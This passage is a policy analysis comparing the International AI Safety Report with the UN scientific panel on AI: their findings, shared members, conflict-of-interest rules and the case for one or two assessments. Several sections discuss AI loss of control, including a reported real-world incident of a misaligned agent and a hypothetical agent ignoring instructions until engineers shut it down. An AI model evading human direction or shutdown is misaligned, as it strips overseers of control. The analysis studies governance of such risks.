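The two groups come closest to contradicting each other on what chatbots do to vulnerable users, a subject neither at the frontier of AI nor special to the UN. Bengio and colleagues write that systematic studies are lacking and that there is no clear evidence that using chatbots causes any particular mental health problem. They mention press accounts of psychosis and suicide as isolated cases. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes in its executive summary that flattering, over-agreeable AI responses have been "linked to" severe incidents, including documented deaths. It gives half a page to the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, based on his mother's testimony to the US Congress, and cites lawsuits.

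Strictly, both statements can be true, since a link is not a cause. The Safety Report looked for studies that could show causation and found none, while the UN Panel treated testimony and litigation as enough to justify a warning. The Panel also had 2026 research on AI and delusions that came too late for the Safety Report. A health ministry reading both would still struggle to tell whether the science had changed in six months or only the threshold for including a case.

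Elections raise a similar problem. The International AI Safety Report describes the real-world use of AI for manipulation as documented but not yet widespread. The UN Panel's overview refers to elections that AI-generated deepfakes "heavily influenced". The Panel's fuller discussion is more careful. It describes the cloned voice of a head of state urging Americans not to vote in a primary, and a Romanian presidential election that a court annulled amid disputed claims about a platform's algorithm. It adds that some experts contest whether such cases amount to interference by AI. This discussion is much closer to the Safety Report than the overview is, so some of the apparent disagreement between the two reports comes from an inconsistency within the UN Panel's report.

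### What the UN Panel took from the Safety Report

The published text bears out Ressa's statement that the UN Panel relied on the Safety Report, but only in part. Besides the duplicate entries for the 2026 edition, the reference list of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has one entry for the first Key Update. The members cite these three entries eight times in all:

- The 2026 edition supports two statements about capabilities: that new training techniques and extra computing power at the time of use keep driving progress, and that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.
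- It supports two statements about governance: that assurance of safety depends largely on the goodwill of developers, and that existing governance instruments are fragmented and mostly corporate.
- The members also cite it for a description of alignment problems, for the misuse of open models, and for the evidence dilemma.
- They cite the first Key Update once, on biological threats.

For employment, persuasion, mental health and cybersecurity, the UN Panel's members went to the original studies or to what companies had published. This is to be expected of an independent assessment, but it also means two groups of experts reviewed much of the same research within six months. The Panel took some framing and a handful of facts from the Safety Report, but not the account of frontier risks on which the rest of the Preliminary Report builds.

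A casual reader would not learn that the Safety Report exists either, because its name appears only in the reference list. In a passage on what makes the UN Panel distinctive, its members describe other assessments as valuable but "limited by geographical mandate, sectoral perspective or lack of continuity", without naming any. They list the summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi as places where developers, governments and scientists talk, but do not mention the scientific report that the Bletchley summit commissioned.

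The clearest borrowing is the "evidence dilemma", the Safety Report's own term, which appears in the Preliminary Report's executive summary, its discussion of measurement and its domain on governance. Only the governance passage credits the source. The Safety Report warns against acting too early as well as too late. The Preliminary Report's executive summary mentions only the second danger, that by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to decide. Its governance discussion partly restores the first by noting that early decisions lack scientific grounding, but the UN Panel's web page presenting the report again mentions only the danger of being too late. Without the risk of premature rules, the dilemma becomes an argument for acting soon, which is a stronger position than the Safety Report takes.

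### Between annual reports

Both groups publish between their annual reports, because a yearly cycle is too slow for AI. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) gave this as the reason for the first Key Update. *First key update* (International AI Safety Report, 2025) came out on 15 October 2025 and covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) followed a month later and covered technical safeguards and risk management. The Expert Advisory Panel advised on that update too, so governments could comment even on a shorter publication.

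Both updates preceded the 2026 edition, and their subjects correspond to its first and third chapters. The Australian government still counted only two Key Updates since January 2025 on web pages it updated on 1 June 2026. The series therefore seems to have paused for at least the first few months after the new edition, when the cyber capabilities of AI models advanced quickly.

The UN Panel has begun to do similar work. On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) announced the Panel's first thematic brief. The brief is devoted to misalignment and loss of control, which had received one main paragraph in July, and discusses them in light of the Hugging Face incident. The members released an advance, unedited version while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly.

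The brief covers the core of the subject matter reserved for the Safety Report. Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the UN Panel, said that three conditions had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. He and his colleagues had organised the Safety Report's section around the same three conditions in February. The brief also reviews incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which is close to the material in the Safety Report's chapter on risk management.

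The members added to the earlier analysis because they had new evidence. In February, Bengio's team knew of such behaviour mostly from laboratory tests. By September the UN Panel could examine a case outside the laboratory, and its members concluded that stopping one incident did not ensure that people could keep control of more capable agents. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also declined to treat uncertainty as a sign that the systems would stay controllable. This position is closer to the Safety Report's conditional treatment than the Panel's July text was.

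The two reports, however, define their central term, loss of control, differently. The UN Panel defines it as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Safety Report's definition also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. An agent that ignores instructions for a day before engineers shut it down might meet the UN Panel's definition but would not meet the Safety Report's. Officials who quote the two bodies side by side could therefore think that the experts disagree about how close the danger is, when the experts are using the same term for different things.

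The choice of subject was not part of a published plan. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed possible briefs on AI and the environment, AI and child safety, and the effectiveness of governance instruments. It also mentioned sectoral briefs on space, quantum technology, legal and judicial systems, and financial markets. The members said the list was open and they would take on new tasks from member states. Most of these subjects lie well outside the 2026 Safety Report, as does the later brief on AI capacity-building. A brief on the environment would fill one of the gaps Bengio's team left when it narrowed its scope, but the list does not include copyright.

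## How far are the same people behind both?

Five of the UN Panel's 40 members (12.5%) have contributed to a full edition of the Safety Report, and four of them (10% of the Panel) worked on the 2026 edition. Three of the five only reviewed drafts. Yoshua Bengio is the only person with a leading role in both projects, which matters more than the number of shared members.

### Counting the shared members

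Anyone can repeat the count from published lists. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists all 40 names with short biographies, and UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* lists the same names without them. The Safety Report's two full editions have contributor pages. For nominated reviewers, the 2026 pages list only the nominating countries and organisations, so the nominees' names have to come from the recommended citation at the back. The citation gives only initials, but a machine-readable version beside it gives first names, which helps to avoid false matches. For example, a search for "Gill" finds both Amandeep Gill, a UN official, and Gill Jolly, New Zealand's nominee.

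| UN Panel member | Nationality on the panel | Role in the 2025 edition | Role in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Canada | Chair | Chair |
| Teresa Ludermir | Brazil | Senior Adviser | Senior Adviser |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Germany | Senior Adviser | Senior Adviser |
| Balaraman Ravindran | India | India's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel | Expert Advisory Panel |
| Hoda Heidari | Iran | Writer | None |

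The other 35 members appear in neither edition, even among the 70 or so informal reviewers whom Bengio and colleagues thank in 2026. The overlap is a smaller proportion of the Safety Report's names, at four of the 93 in its 2026 citation (about 4%) and five of the 96 for the 2025 edition.

A stricter count would include only people who wrote the text. None of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition sits on the UN Panel, so Bengio is the only overlap for that edition. Heidari, an Iranian computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, helped to write the 2025 edition and the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2024). A comparison by country would miss Heidari's work on the 2025 edition, because Iran has never nominated a reviewer for a full edition.

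India's government nominated Ravindran to the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel, whereas he sits on the UN Panel in a personal capacity. Even if his views are the same in both roles, his comments on a Safety Report draft may reflect his government's concerns, which his work for the UN should not.

Other panel members have looser ties to the Safety Report through their employers. Joëlle Barral works at Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft and Maximilian Nickel at Meta, and all three companies reviewed both full editions. Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, which reviewed the 2025 edition. The count excludes these members because the Safety Report's lists do not show which employees wrote a company's comments.

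### The secretariats

The two secretariats share no named staff. The Safety Report's two full editions and the two Key Updates of late 2025 between them list 19 secretariat staff from the UK's AI institute and Mila. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists 21 people in its secretariat, including editors and rapporteurs.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Digital and Emerging Technologies, is the link between the two. He coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat and is also the "A. Gill" in the Safety Report's citation. The UK government's July 2025 list of the report's Expert Advisory Panel names him, with his full title, as the UN's nominee, and he had the same role in the 2025 edition. He is not a member of the UN Panel, so he is not counted among the shared members.

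After Gill had advised on the Safety Report, his office was one of the three UN bodies that reviewed applications to the UN Panel, including those of five contributors to the report. This doesn't show favouritism, because experience of writing or reviewing an international assessment is an obvious qualification for the panel, and the Secretary-General and the General Assembly made the later decisions.

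The lists may also understate the overlap among staff. Mila announced in July that "several members of the Mila community" had contributed to the Preliminary Report, but named only Bengio. The UN's list of secretariat staff gives only UN affiliations. Some of the Mila staff in the Safety Report's secretariat could have helped Bengio informally with his UN work, but there is no public record of whether they did.

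### How Bengio came to hold two posts

Bengio has chaired the Safety Report since November 2023. When he joined the UN's AI panel, he already sat on the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, an internal group that advises the UN's leadership on all fields of science. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), posted on his website on 6 February 2026, announced the second edition and named him as its chair. The General Assembly appointed him to the UN Panel six days later, and its members elected him co-chair on 3 March.

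The Panel's members almost certainly knew that Bengio also led the Safety Report. When he spoke beside the Secretary-General at a public session in February, Digital Watch listed both that role and his appointment to the UN Panel. The rules also limited the members' choice by requiring one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

Bengio chaired the latest edition of the Safety Report, but it is less certain who will lead the next one. His biography on the UN page mentions his university, Mila, his Turing Award and LawZero, the AI safety research non-profit he co-leads as co-president. It leaves out the Safety Report, so a delegate who looks him up on the UN's website will not learn that he led it. Mila's July announcement leaves it out too. Neither omission suggests that he has stepped down, as the UN biography is only two sentences long.

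Bengio has final say over the Safety Report's text, but on the UN Panel he needs the broad agreement of 39 colleagues. If he wanted the two reports to agree, he could do far more through the Safety Report.

Bengio has said little in public about combining the posts. According to UN Transcripts, he told the General Assembly in June that the panel should be independent of any company, government or institution, "even the UN itself", but he was describing the panel as a whole. At the 1 July press briefing for the Preliminary Report, he said that governments faced "what has been called an evidence dilemma". In the UN's automatic transcript, he does not mention at that point that the phrase came from his other report.

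Bengio separates his official views from his personal ones. In a Transformer interview about the 2026 Safety Report, he spoke as a researcher, not as the report's chair, when he argued that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. Ressa made a similar distinction on 1 July when a journalist asked what would happen if governments ignored the UN Panel. Such distinctions keep personal opinions separate from both reports, but they do not help when Bengio's two official roles bear on the same decision, such as when the UN Panel considers a brief on a subject that the Safety Report already covers.

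### Conflict-of-interest rules

Chairing another assessment is plainly a professional interest that UN Panel members must disclose, but disclosing it adds nothing because everyone involved already knows. A recusal rule would be more useful. It might require Bengio to leave the room, or at least hand over the chair, while members discuss how much to rely on the Safety Report. The panel has published no such rule.

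Governments set the rules of procedure for the climate and biodiversity panels, and those rules include a conflict-of-interest policy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. The UN Panel's co-chairs have to write its rules, so Bengio helps write the ones that apply to his own two posts. Ressa and any vice-chairs can check him, but they are also writing rules for themselves.

The limit of two UN Panel members per affiliation does not prevent this overlap either, because work on the Safety Report does not count as an affiliation. If it did, the four Panel members who worked on the 2026 edition would be twice the number allowed.

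The fullest criticism of these arrangements comes from Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, they object that the panel has published no declarations of members' interests. They compare it with the European Medicines Agency, which puts individual declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization, which discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. The researchers want the UN Panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee with recusal rules. They also want the panel's scientific work clearly separated from its secretariat, because Gill's office has policy aims of its own.

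They come close to the question of Bengio's dual role but name neither him nor the Safety Report. In their view, the Preliminary Report puts more emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk than on the harms of existing systems, and so mirrors the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they object that the panel never explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the membership.

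The Preliminary Report only partly supports this charge. Its executive summary warns of catastrophic outcomes, but loss of control got one main paragraph, while human rights and child safety each had their own domain. The panel's decision in September to devote its first thematic brief to loss of control, one of Bengio's main concerns, fits the charge better. But the Hugging Face incident had just given the members a good reason to choose that subject, whoever chaired the panel. A published account of how the panel picks its subjects would help settle the matter.

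No one appears to have published a criticism of the dual role itself, or a reply to one. The closest thing to a reply is Ressa's statement in June, before the Umeå article was published, that members raise concerns about undue influence among themselves. Virginia Dignum, who co-wrote the article, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. It is hard to find people who know this field well and have no connection with any of its institutions.

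### What shared members can pass on

The practical case for shared membership is that someone who works on both reports can explain one team's methods to the other, point out a study that one team has missed, and warn that the two drafts are about to contradict each other. None of this requires a formal agreement between the two bodies.

So far, influence can have run only from the Safety Report to the UN Panel, because Bengio's team finished the 2026 report before the General Assembly appointed the panel's members. Those members could read the complete report, and four of them had worked on it. This probably explains why the September brief uses the same three conditions as the Safety Report in its account of loss of control.

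Shared members did not prevent avoidable mismatches, such as the UN Panel's outdated citation on biological threats and the two definitions of loss of control. Bengio had led the work on one definition and co-chaired the panel that adopted the other. The four shared members were drafting under pressure in several working groups and evidently could not check everything. Some of them may also have noticed the difference, and the other members may have preferred their own wording.

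Confidentiality also limits what they can pass on. In a statement in June, the EU's delegate said that organisations with ties to panel members should have no access to the panel's internal deliberations, but also asked how the panel would maintain "synergies" with other AI initiatives. These aims are in tension, because a rule that prevents Google DeepMind from seeing a draft through Barral should also prevent the Safety Report's secretariat from seeing it through Bengio.

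Confidentiality doesn't prevent panel members from discussing published work. If Ludermir advises on the next Safety Report, she could tell its writers that their definition of loss of control differs from the one in the UN's brief. She could not tell them what the panel plans to write about it in its 2027 report, although this would be more useful because both texts could still change.

### Why agreement may count for less

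Shared membership also makes agreement between the two reports weaker evidence that they are right. Two groups of experts who reach the same conclusion separately act as a check on each other, but groups that share members or rely on the same sources can make the same mistake.

Suppose an official thinks a claim about AI is as likely to be true as false. Two teams assess it, and each endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true to 80%. If the teams work independently, both will endorse a true claim 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and a false one 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so two endorsements raise the probability to 64 ÷ (64 + 4), or 94%.

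Suppose the second team adopts the first team's conclusion half the time and otherwise judges for itself. Both teams then endorse a true claim 72% of the time (0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8)) and a false one 12% of the time (0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)). The probability that a claim endorsed by both is true falls to 72 ÷ (72 + 12), or 86%. The second report raises the official's confidence by 6 percentage points instead of 14, and joint mistakes are three times as common.

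| How often the second team follows the first | Both endorse a true claim | Both endorse a false claim | Probability that a claim is true once both endorse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| One time in ten | 66% | 6% | 92% |
| Half the time | 72% | 12% | 86% |
| Always | 80% | 20% | 80% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real rate for the two AI bodies. It can't be inferred from the 10% overlap in membership. Three of the four shared members on the 2026 edition were reviewers, whose comments the writers could ignore, so they may add very little to the rate. Bengio could add much more than one person's share, because other members may defer to him on frontier AI. But 35 of the panel's members had no part in either full edition, and they had every opportunity to object.

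The two groups' reliance on the same evidence is probably a bigger problem than their overlap in people. At the July briefing Ressa described scientists from every region who "looked at the same evidence and arrived at the same place". She meant this as a sign of strength, and it does show that nationality did not determine the conclusions, but it does not protect the panel from a flaw in the evidence. Both groups rely on measurements of how quickly the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. An error in the measurement method would mislead both groups even if they had no members in common.

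Research by AI companies is a particular concern because they have a stake in the results. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN Panel warns against relying on developers to assess their own systems, yet bases many of its claims about capabilities on evidence from developers or people close to them. The Safety Report also uses much evidence of this kind, but it puts an asterisk beside each reference that was published by a for-profit AI company or has mostly company-affiliated authors. The UN Panel's reference list has no equivalent, so readers have to work out from the titles whether both reports rely on the same company's figures.

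Having members in common makes the two groups' agreement weaker evidence, but their disagreements must still come from separate judgement, because a team that copies another can only agree with it. The two groups interpreted the Danish and American employment figures differently, which suggests that the UN Panel's members worked through that research themselves. Where they then agree with the Safety Report, for instance that economists are divided over AI's long-term effects on work, an official can give the agreement nearly full weight. The shared analysis of loss of control deserves less weight, because Bengio led one group, co-chaired the other, and presented the same three conditions for both.

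## Are two assessments better than one?

Two assessments are probably better than one, but the original argument for having two is not the best reason to keep both. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues proposed that the UN write a slow, broad report together with governments, while independent scientists wrote a fast one on advanced AI. The General Assembly instead created a second fast report by independent scientists. The two bodies therefore differ much less than Pouget and colleagues intended, which strengthens the complaint that they use up experts' time and confuse governments.

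### Why one report could not do everything

The proposal came out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University. Some of its 24 signatories had ties to one of the two projects. Kwan Yee Ng had helped write the interim Safety Report, and Claire Dennis advised a UN research centre.

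Pouget and colleagues described an ideal assessment that would come out at least once a year, cover every important issue, meet high scientific standards and persuade governments around the world to accept its findings. They argued that no single process could be fast, broad, scientifically independent and politically accepted, because each of these goals conflicts with another.

Many low-income countries, and ambitious AI powers such as China and France, worry about missing out on the technology, so they may not support a report that covers only its most advanced risks. Adding benefits and economic questions would win them over, but the work would take longer and governments would have more to disagree about. Britain and the United States might then object that the extra topics diluted the discussion of risk.

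Independence from governments conflicts with political acceptance. Much of the best research on advanced AI appears without peer review, and companies keep much of the relevant data to themselves. Pouget and colleagues would have scientists who answer to no government judge which evidence to trust. But officials are more likely to accept findings they helped to write. Their involvement slows the drafting, and they may bargain over the wording, especially where the evidence is uncertain. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

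These conflicts are a good reason to have two processes, but not necessarily two organisations. Pouget and colleagues considered letting the UN run both and decided that the political process could compromise the independent one. Robert Trager, a core contributor to their paper, later co-wrote the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), which proposed a single UN panel with expert working groups and an advisory council that would review the annual report. The UN had already promised to create a panel, so this advice was not a change of mind about having two reports. The proposal does assume, however, that one institution can manage much of the conflict between the two processes.

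### A slow report and a fast one

For the UN's report, Pouget and colleagues recommended a process like the IPCC's, in which representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They valued the bargaining itself, because officials who have worked on a text take it with them into other negotiations. They conceded that this model might be too ambitious, since later imitators had gained less influence and the IPCC had become more politicised. IPBES, the biodiversity panel, offered a looser model, in which working groups form and dissolve as needed and can use government reports and indigenous knowledge as well as journal articles.

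They advised against copying UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation. The General Assembly appoints that committee, and governments supply data and review drafts but do not approve them. They argued that this works partly because radiation science is fairly stable, the committee avoids the economic benefits of nuclear technology, and only 31 countries sit on it. AI, by contrast, changes quickly, its economics are central to the politics, and every country has an interest in it.

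The second report would continue the work Bengio's team had begun. Independent academics would write it at least once a year and control the text, and it would cover only the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse the list of questions but would do little more. That freedom would let the writers discuss forecasts and scenarios, which officials would find especially hard to agree on. Unlike the British-run report, it would have a permanent host and long-term funding.

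Pouget and colleagues rated three possible hosts:

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The safety institutes were likely to know advanced AI best, but only ten countries and the EU had committed to setting one up. The OECD had long experience of yearly expert reports, but China was not a member and was unlikely to join the work as an equal. The International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation of scientific bodies from around the world, usually raised its money project by project. No candidate rated well on every criterion, and Pouget and colleagues offered these ratings only as a starting point.

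They also wanted the two reports to be linked. In a memorandum of understanding, the UN could formally request the independent report each year and explain how it would use the findings. Each body could admit the other as a member or observer, and the two could hold joint events and share advisers, experts or staff.

But they warned against too close a connection. The independent report would lose its speed if it had to wait for a UN decision, and its writers would lose their independence if they felt pressure to match the UN's findings. If the UN took its whole account of advanced AI from one outside report, member states with no part in that report might reject the result. A report could also influence the UN without formal links. The Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government published in 2006, influenced UN work on its merits.

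One of their less noticed suggestions was that a trusted intermediary, perhaps a safety institute, could collect data from AI companies, remove sensitive details and pass the rest to scientists. If both assessments used the same intermediary, companies would not have to answer the same request twice, and neither group of experts would depend on private favours from a developer.

### What the General Assembly created

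The General Assembly gave the UN Panel the wide subject matter of the slow report, but the timetable and authorship of the fast one.

| | Slow UN report, as proposed | Fast independent report, as proposed | UN Panel, as created |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Every few years | At least yearly | Yearly |
| Subject | A wide range of AI risks and benefits | Risks of advanced AI | Risks, opportunities and impacts of non-military AI |
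| Who writes | Scientists, working with governments | Independent academics | 40 independent experts |
| What governments do | Help set the scope and approve the summary | Endorse the questions, at most | Appoint the members and question the co-chairs |
| Home | The UN | An international body outside the UN | The UN |

An earlier draft of the resolution, dated 15 May 2025, gave governments more control. *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), from CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks, describes a committee of 20 that would have appointed the Panel's members. A plenary of member states would have elected half of that committee. The final resolution dropped this arrangement. But even the May draft called for a yearly report, which would have left governments little time to negotiate the text.

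Pouget and colleagues discussed three UN models and advised against one of them, the radiation committee. The Panel is closest to that model, and governments do not even review its drafts. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the content on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every state. The content on risk does not appear to have been diluted so far, since the Panel devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control. Its legitimacy is harder to judge. Governments have no ownership of the text, but they appointed the people who wrote it, and many that never took part in the Safety Report have welcomed the Panel.

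Pouget and colleagues were partly right about speed. Bengio's team delivered an interim report six months after the Bletchley summit, whereas the UN's Preliminary Report came 22 months after its Advisory Body's recommendation. But the Panel's members published it within four months of meeting, which they could not have done if governments had been negotiating each line.

The argument about conflicting goals therefore holds up better than the plan based on it. The Panel's members worked quickly, covered a broad range of topics and kept a good deal of independence, but their coverage was thin and came without government approval. The Safety Report supplies the missing depth on advanced AI. Having two reports still solves only part of the original problem, because governments did not help write either one, and their involvement was the main thing the UN was supposed to add.

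The General Assembly may still have made the better choice. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, questioned in *UN role in international AI governance* whether the IPCC was a suitable model at all, because the evidence on AI changes much faster than the evidence on climate. It suggested that the UN might do better to convene the AI safety institutes and spread good practice. The main problem with a report written by governments is how long it takes. The Safety Report's account of AI's hacking abilities was out of date within months, and even on the three-year cycle that the Council on Foreign Relations article gives for IPBES, a report begun in March 2026 would come out in 2029.

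Pouget and colleagues also conceded in 2024 that if only one process were possible, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable. Now that such a report exists, a government that wants to stop paying for the Safety Report can quote the people who argued hardest for keeping it. But they were writing about which process could survive, and they doubted that the UN could match the technical knowledge of the British institute that supported Bengio's team. Judging by the two reports' chapters on safeguards and biological misuse, that doubt was justified.

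### The case for one body

The idea of a single body predates both assessments. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) recounts that Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI in 2018. The United States vetoed it at the G7, and the talks moved to the OECD.

Few people, if any, appear to have publicly proposed closing either of the current assessments, and no delegate did so when the General Assembly questioned the Panel's co-chairs in June 2026. People object instead to duplication, and they disagree about who should give way.

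During the UN negotiations in April 2025, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), a business federation, asked for the Panel to "synthesize, distil and collate" information from bodies such as the OECD and the AI safety institutes. It also objected to the Panel starting its own analysis of capacity-building, because existing initiatives could supply one.

Developing countries want the UN at the centre. According to UN Transcripts, the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 states, told the June meeting that the Panel should work with existing UN initiatives and avoid duplicating them. Brazil's delegate warned that institutional, political and technical fragmentation would make it harder to use AI for development. Neither mentioned the Safety Report, which only the British delegate named as something the Panel might duplicate. A business federation and the Group of 77 could therefore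 both oppose duplication but disagree about which report to keep.

Others would keep the separate bodies and connect them better. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) recommended holding the Global Dialogue within existing summits to reduce duplication. Chatham House also wanted countries and scientists involved in several initiatives, including Britain, to link those initiatives. Speakers at a UN Foundation event in February, which *Multilateral AI Diplomacy (2026)* summarises, also asked for coherence with UN processes and with outside efforts such as regional AI forums.

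The most practical objection to two assessments is the demand on experts' time. Cihon and colleagues point out that when several organisations work on AI, each has to find its own machine-learning specialists, who are scarce and expensive. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, raised a related worry in *Towards consensus on AI science and governance*. The UN Panel does not pay its members, and qualified people in poorer countries may already be overstretched in their regular jobs. Ressa told the General Assembly that every member had spent far more time on the work than expected.

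So far the two bodies have mostly drawn on different people. The demands on shared experts will probably grow if the Panel adds outside review to its 2027 report, as Bengio has suggested. The specialists best able to check a chapter on loss of control or biological misuse are largely those who already comment on the Safety Report.

Small delegations have a different complaint, that each new institution brings more meetings to attend and documents to follow. Cihon and colleagues found that in environmental diplomacy these demands made it harder for poorer states to take part. Creating the UN Panel itself took five drafts of the resolution and 12 rounds of consultation with member states between January and June 2025, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page. The Caribbean Community's delegate told the June 2026 meeting about a UNESCO policy roadmap, a regional task force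 and a Caribbean AI forum planned for late July, all in addition to the Global Dialogue.

Closing the Safety Report would do little about this. A government only has to nominate one reviewer, and most nominate none. A small mission in New York would mainly be spared reading another long document.

Mixed messages could do more harm. For years the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases, while other negotiators were trying to limit global warming. Cihon and colleagues give this as an example of what can happen when no institution has authority over the others. Contradictions between two scientific reports cannot do as much damage, because neither report makes rules. But a parliament could write the UN Panel's wide definition of loss of control into one law and the Safety Report's narrow definition into another.

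Governments may also choose whichever report suits them. Scholars call the wider practice forum shopping, and powerful states are best at it. When a UN trade body tried to deal with intellectual property, rich countries moved the subject first to a specialised agency and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of poorer ones. Choosing between scientific reports is easier, because a government does not have to move the discussion. On chatbots and mental health, governments can quote the Safety Report to oppose new rules or the UN Panel to support them. A single report would make this harder, though governments would still quote it selectively.

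### When overlap helps and when it harms

Research on regime complexes can help weigh these costs. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2010) compared overlapping institutions with the single institution that governments could realistically agree on. They accepted that an ideal single body would be better, but argued that when states' interests diverge and nobody is sure what will work, negotiators tend to produce a weak institution that then gets in the way of alternatives.

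Their main example was the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol that paid for emission cuts in developing countries. Studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds or more of its credits did not represent real cuts. Because the scheme had a monopoly, it was very hard to fix, and nobody could easily set up a stricter rival. Several linked institutions would have let groups of countries move at their own pace, try different methods and keep the ones that worked.

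Keohane and Victor did not think overlap was good in itself. It does harm when institutions contradict each other, when each can block the rest, or when states look for the forum with the weakest rules. The effect of overlap depends largely on how the institutions are connected.

By these conditions, two AI assessments should do more good than harm. Uncertainty about AI is high, governments want different things from it, and neither body can delay or veto the other's publications. When AI's hacking abilities improved sharply in the spring of 2026, the UN Panel could report on them without waiting for the next Safety Report. The Safety Report already contained a proper account of biological misuse, which the Panel's members had no room for.

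This theory concerns regulation, however, and applies less neatly to science, because countries may need different rules but share the same facts. Keohane and Victor describe the IPCC as a body with universal membership that supplies consensus knowledge for everyone, while individual governments also commission their own studies, such as the Stern Review. They tentatively suggest that the UN's climate convention should instruct technical bodies to assess evidence, as part of the work that is best done for all states together. By analogy, the UN Panel should produce the main assessment of AI, and the Safety Report should supplement it. But at present the Safety Report is much longer than the Panel's report and considerably better on the risks of advanced AI.

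Keohane and Victor list six criteria for judging a regime complex. Two of them, effectiveness and determinacy, mostly concern rules that states must follow, and neither AI body makes any. The other four apply more easily:

- **Coherence** requires the parts to be compatible and to reinforce each other. The two reports' findings are mostly compatible, but only the UN Panel has had the chance to use the other's work.
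- **Accountability** means that someone can judge the institutions against a standard and impose consequences. The General Assembly can question the Panel and may reconsider its terms in 2027. Apart from the British government, nobody has comparable power over the Safety Report.
- **Sustainability** means surviving political shocks. Each body is vulnerable, because the Panel faces that review and the Safety Report has no permanent home, but one could continue if the other closed.
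- **Epistemic quality** includes agreement with scientific knowledge and the ability to correct mistakes. Here a second assessment is most useful, as long as its writers examine the evidence for themselves.

Even a good score would not guarantee results. The published version of *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011) defended the overlapping climate institutions as the best arrangement available, but found little reason to expect them to cut emissions fast enough.

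Cihon and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI but were less sure of the answer. They feared that governments might create a central institution too weak to be useful but too established to replace, which they called "a fate worse than fragmentation". A system of several bodies is less exposed to this risk because all of them would have to fail at once.

Their analysis of lobbying is less favourable to having two bodies. A single institution gives companies one obvious target, but when there are several, the richest participants can afford to be present in all of them. This has already happened with the AI assessments. Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta take part in both, while most developing countries have nobody in the Safety Report's process. The UN Panel gave those countries a voice, but it also gave the companies a second body to influence.

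Matthijs Maas, who wrote the 2020 paper with Cihon and Kemp, also contributed to the 2024 Carnegie proposal. The earlier paper left open the choice between one institution and many, and recommended monitoring existing institutions for signs of conflict, efforts to coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. It suggested using surveys of officials, citation analysis and automated comparison of texts, and proposed that the OECD or the UN's board of agency heads regularly review the results.

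The two AI assessments have fairly few conflicts, though officials could misread some small differences in wording and emphasis. They are less well coordinated. The UN, the OECD and the EU have had nominees on the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel, which is a version of the observer status that Pouget and colleagues recommended. A few experts have worked for both bodies, and the Preliminary Report cites the Safety Report. These links allow each group to learn what the other has published, but they do not settle which group will cover which topics.

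The UN Panel took up development questions and the benefits of AI, which the Safety Report had largely left out. But neither group has properly reviewed copyright or military AI, and their overlap on loss of control has grown since February.

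## Do the two bodies compete for governments, authority and money?

The UN Panel and the Safety Report compete mildly for authority and hardly at all for governments, and neither has visibly taken money from the other. The rivalry is sharper between states, chiefly the United States and China, and between the forums those states prefer. The two kinds of rivalry are easy to confuse because each assessment is tied to a forum, so a government may reject a report because it objects to the meeting that receives it.

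### The vote on the UN Panel's members

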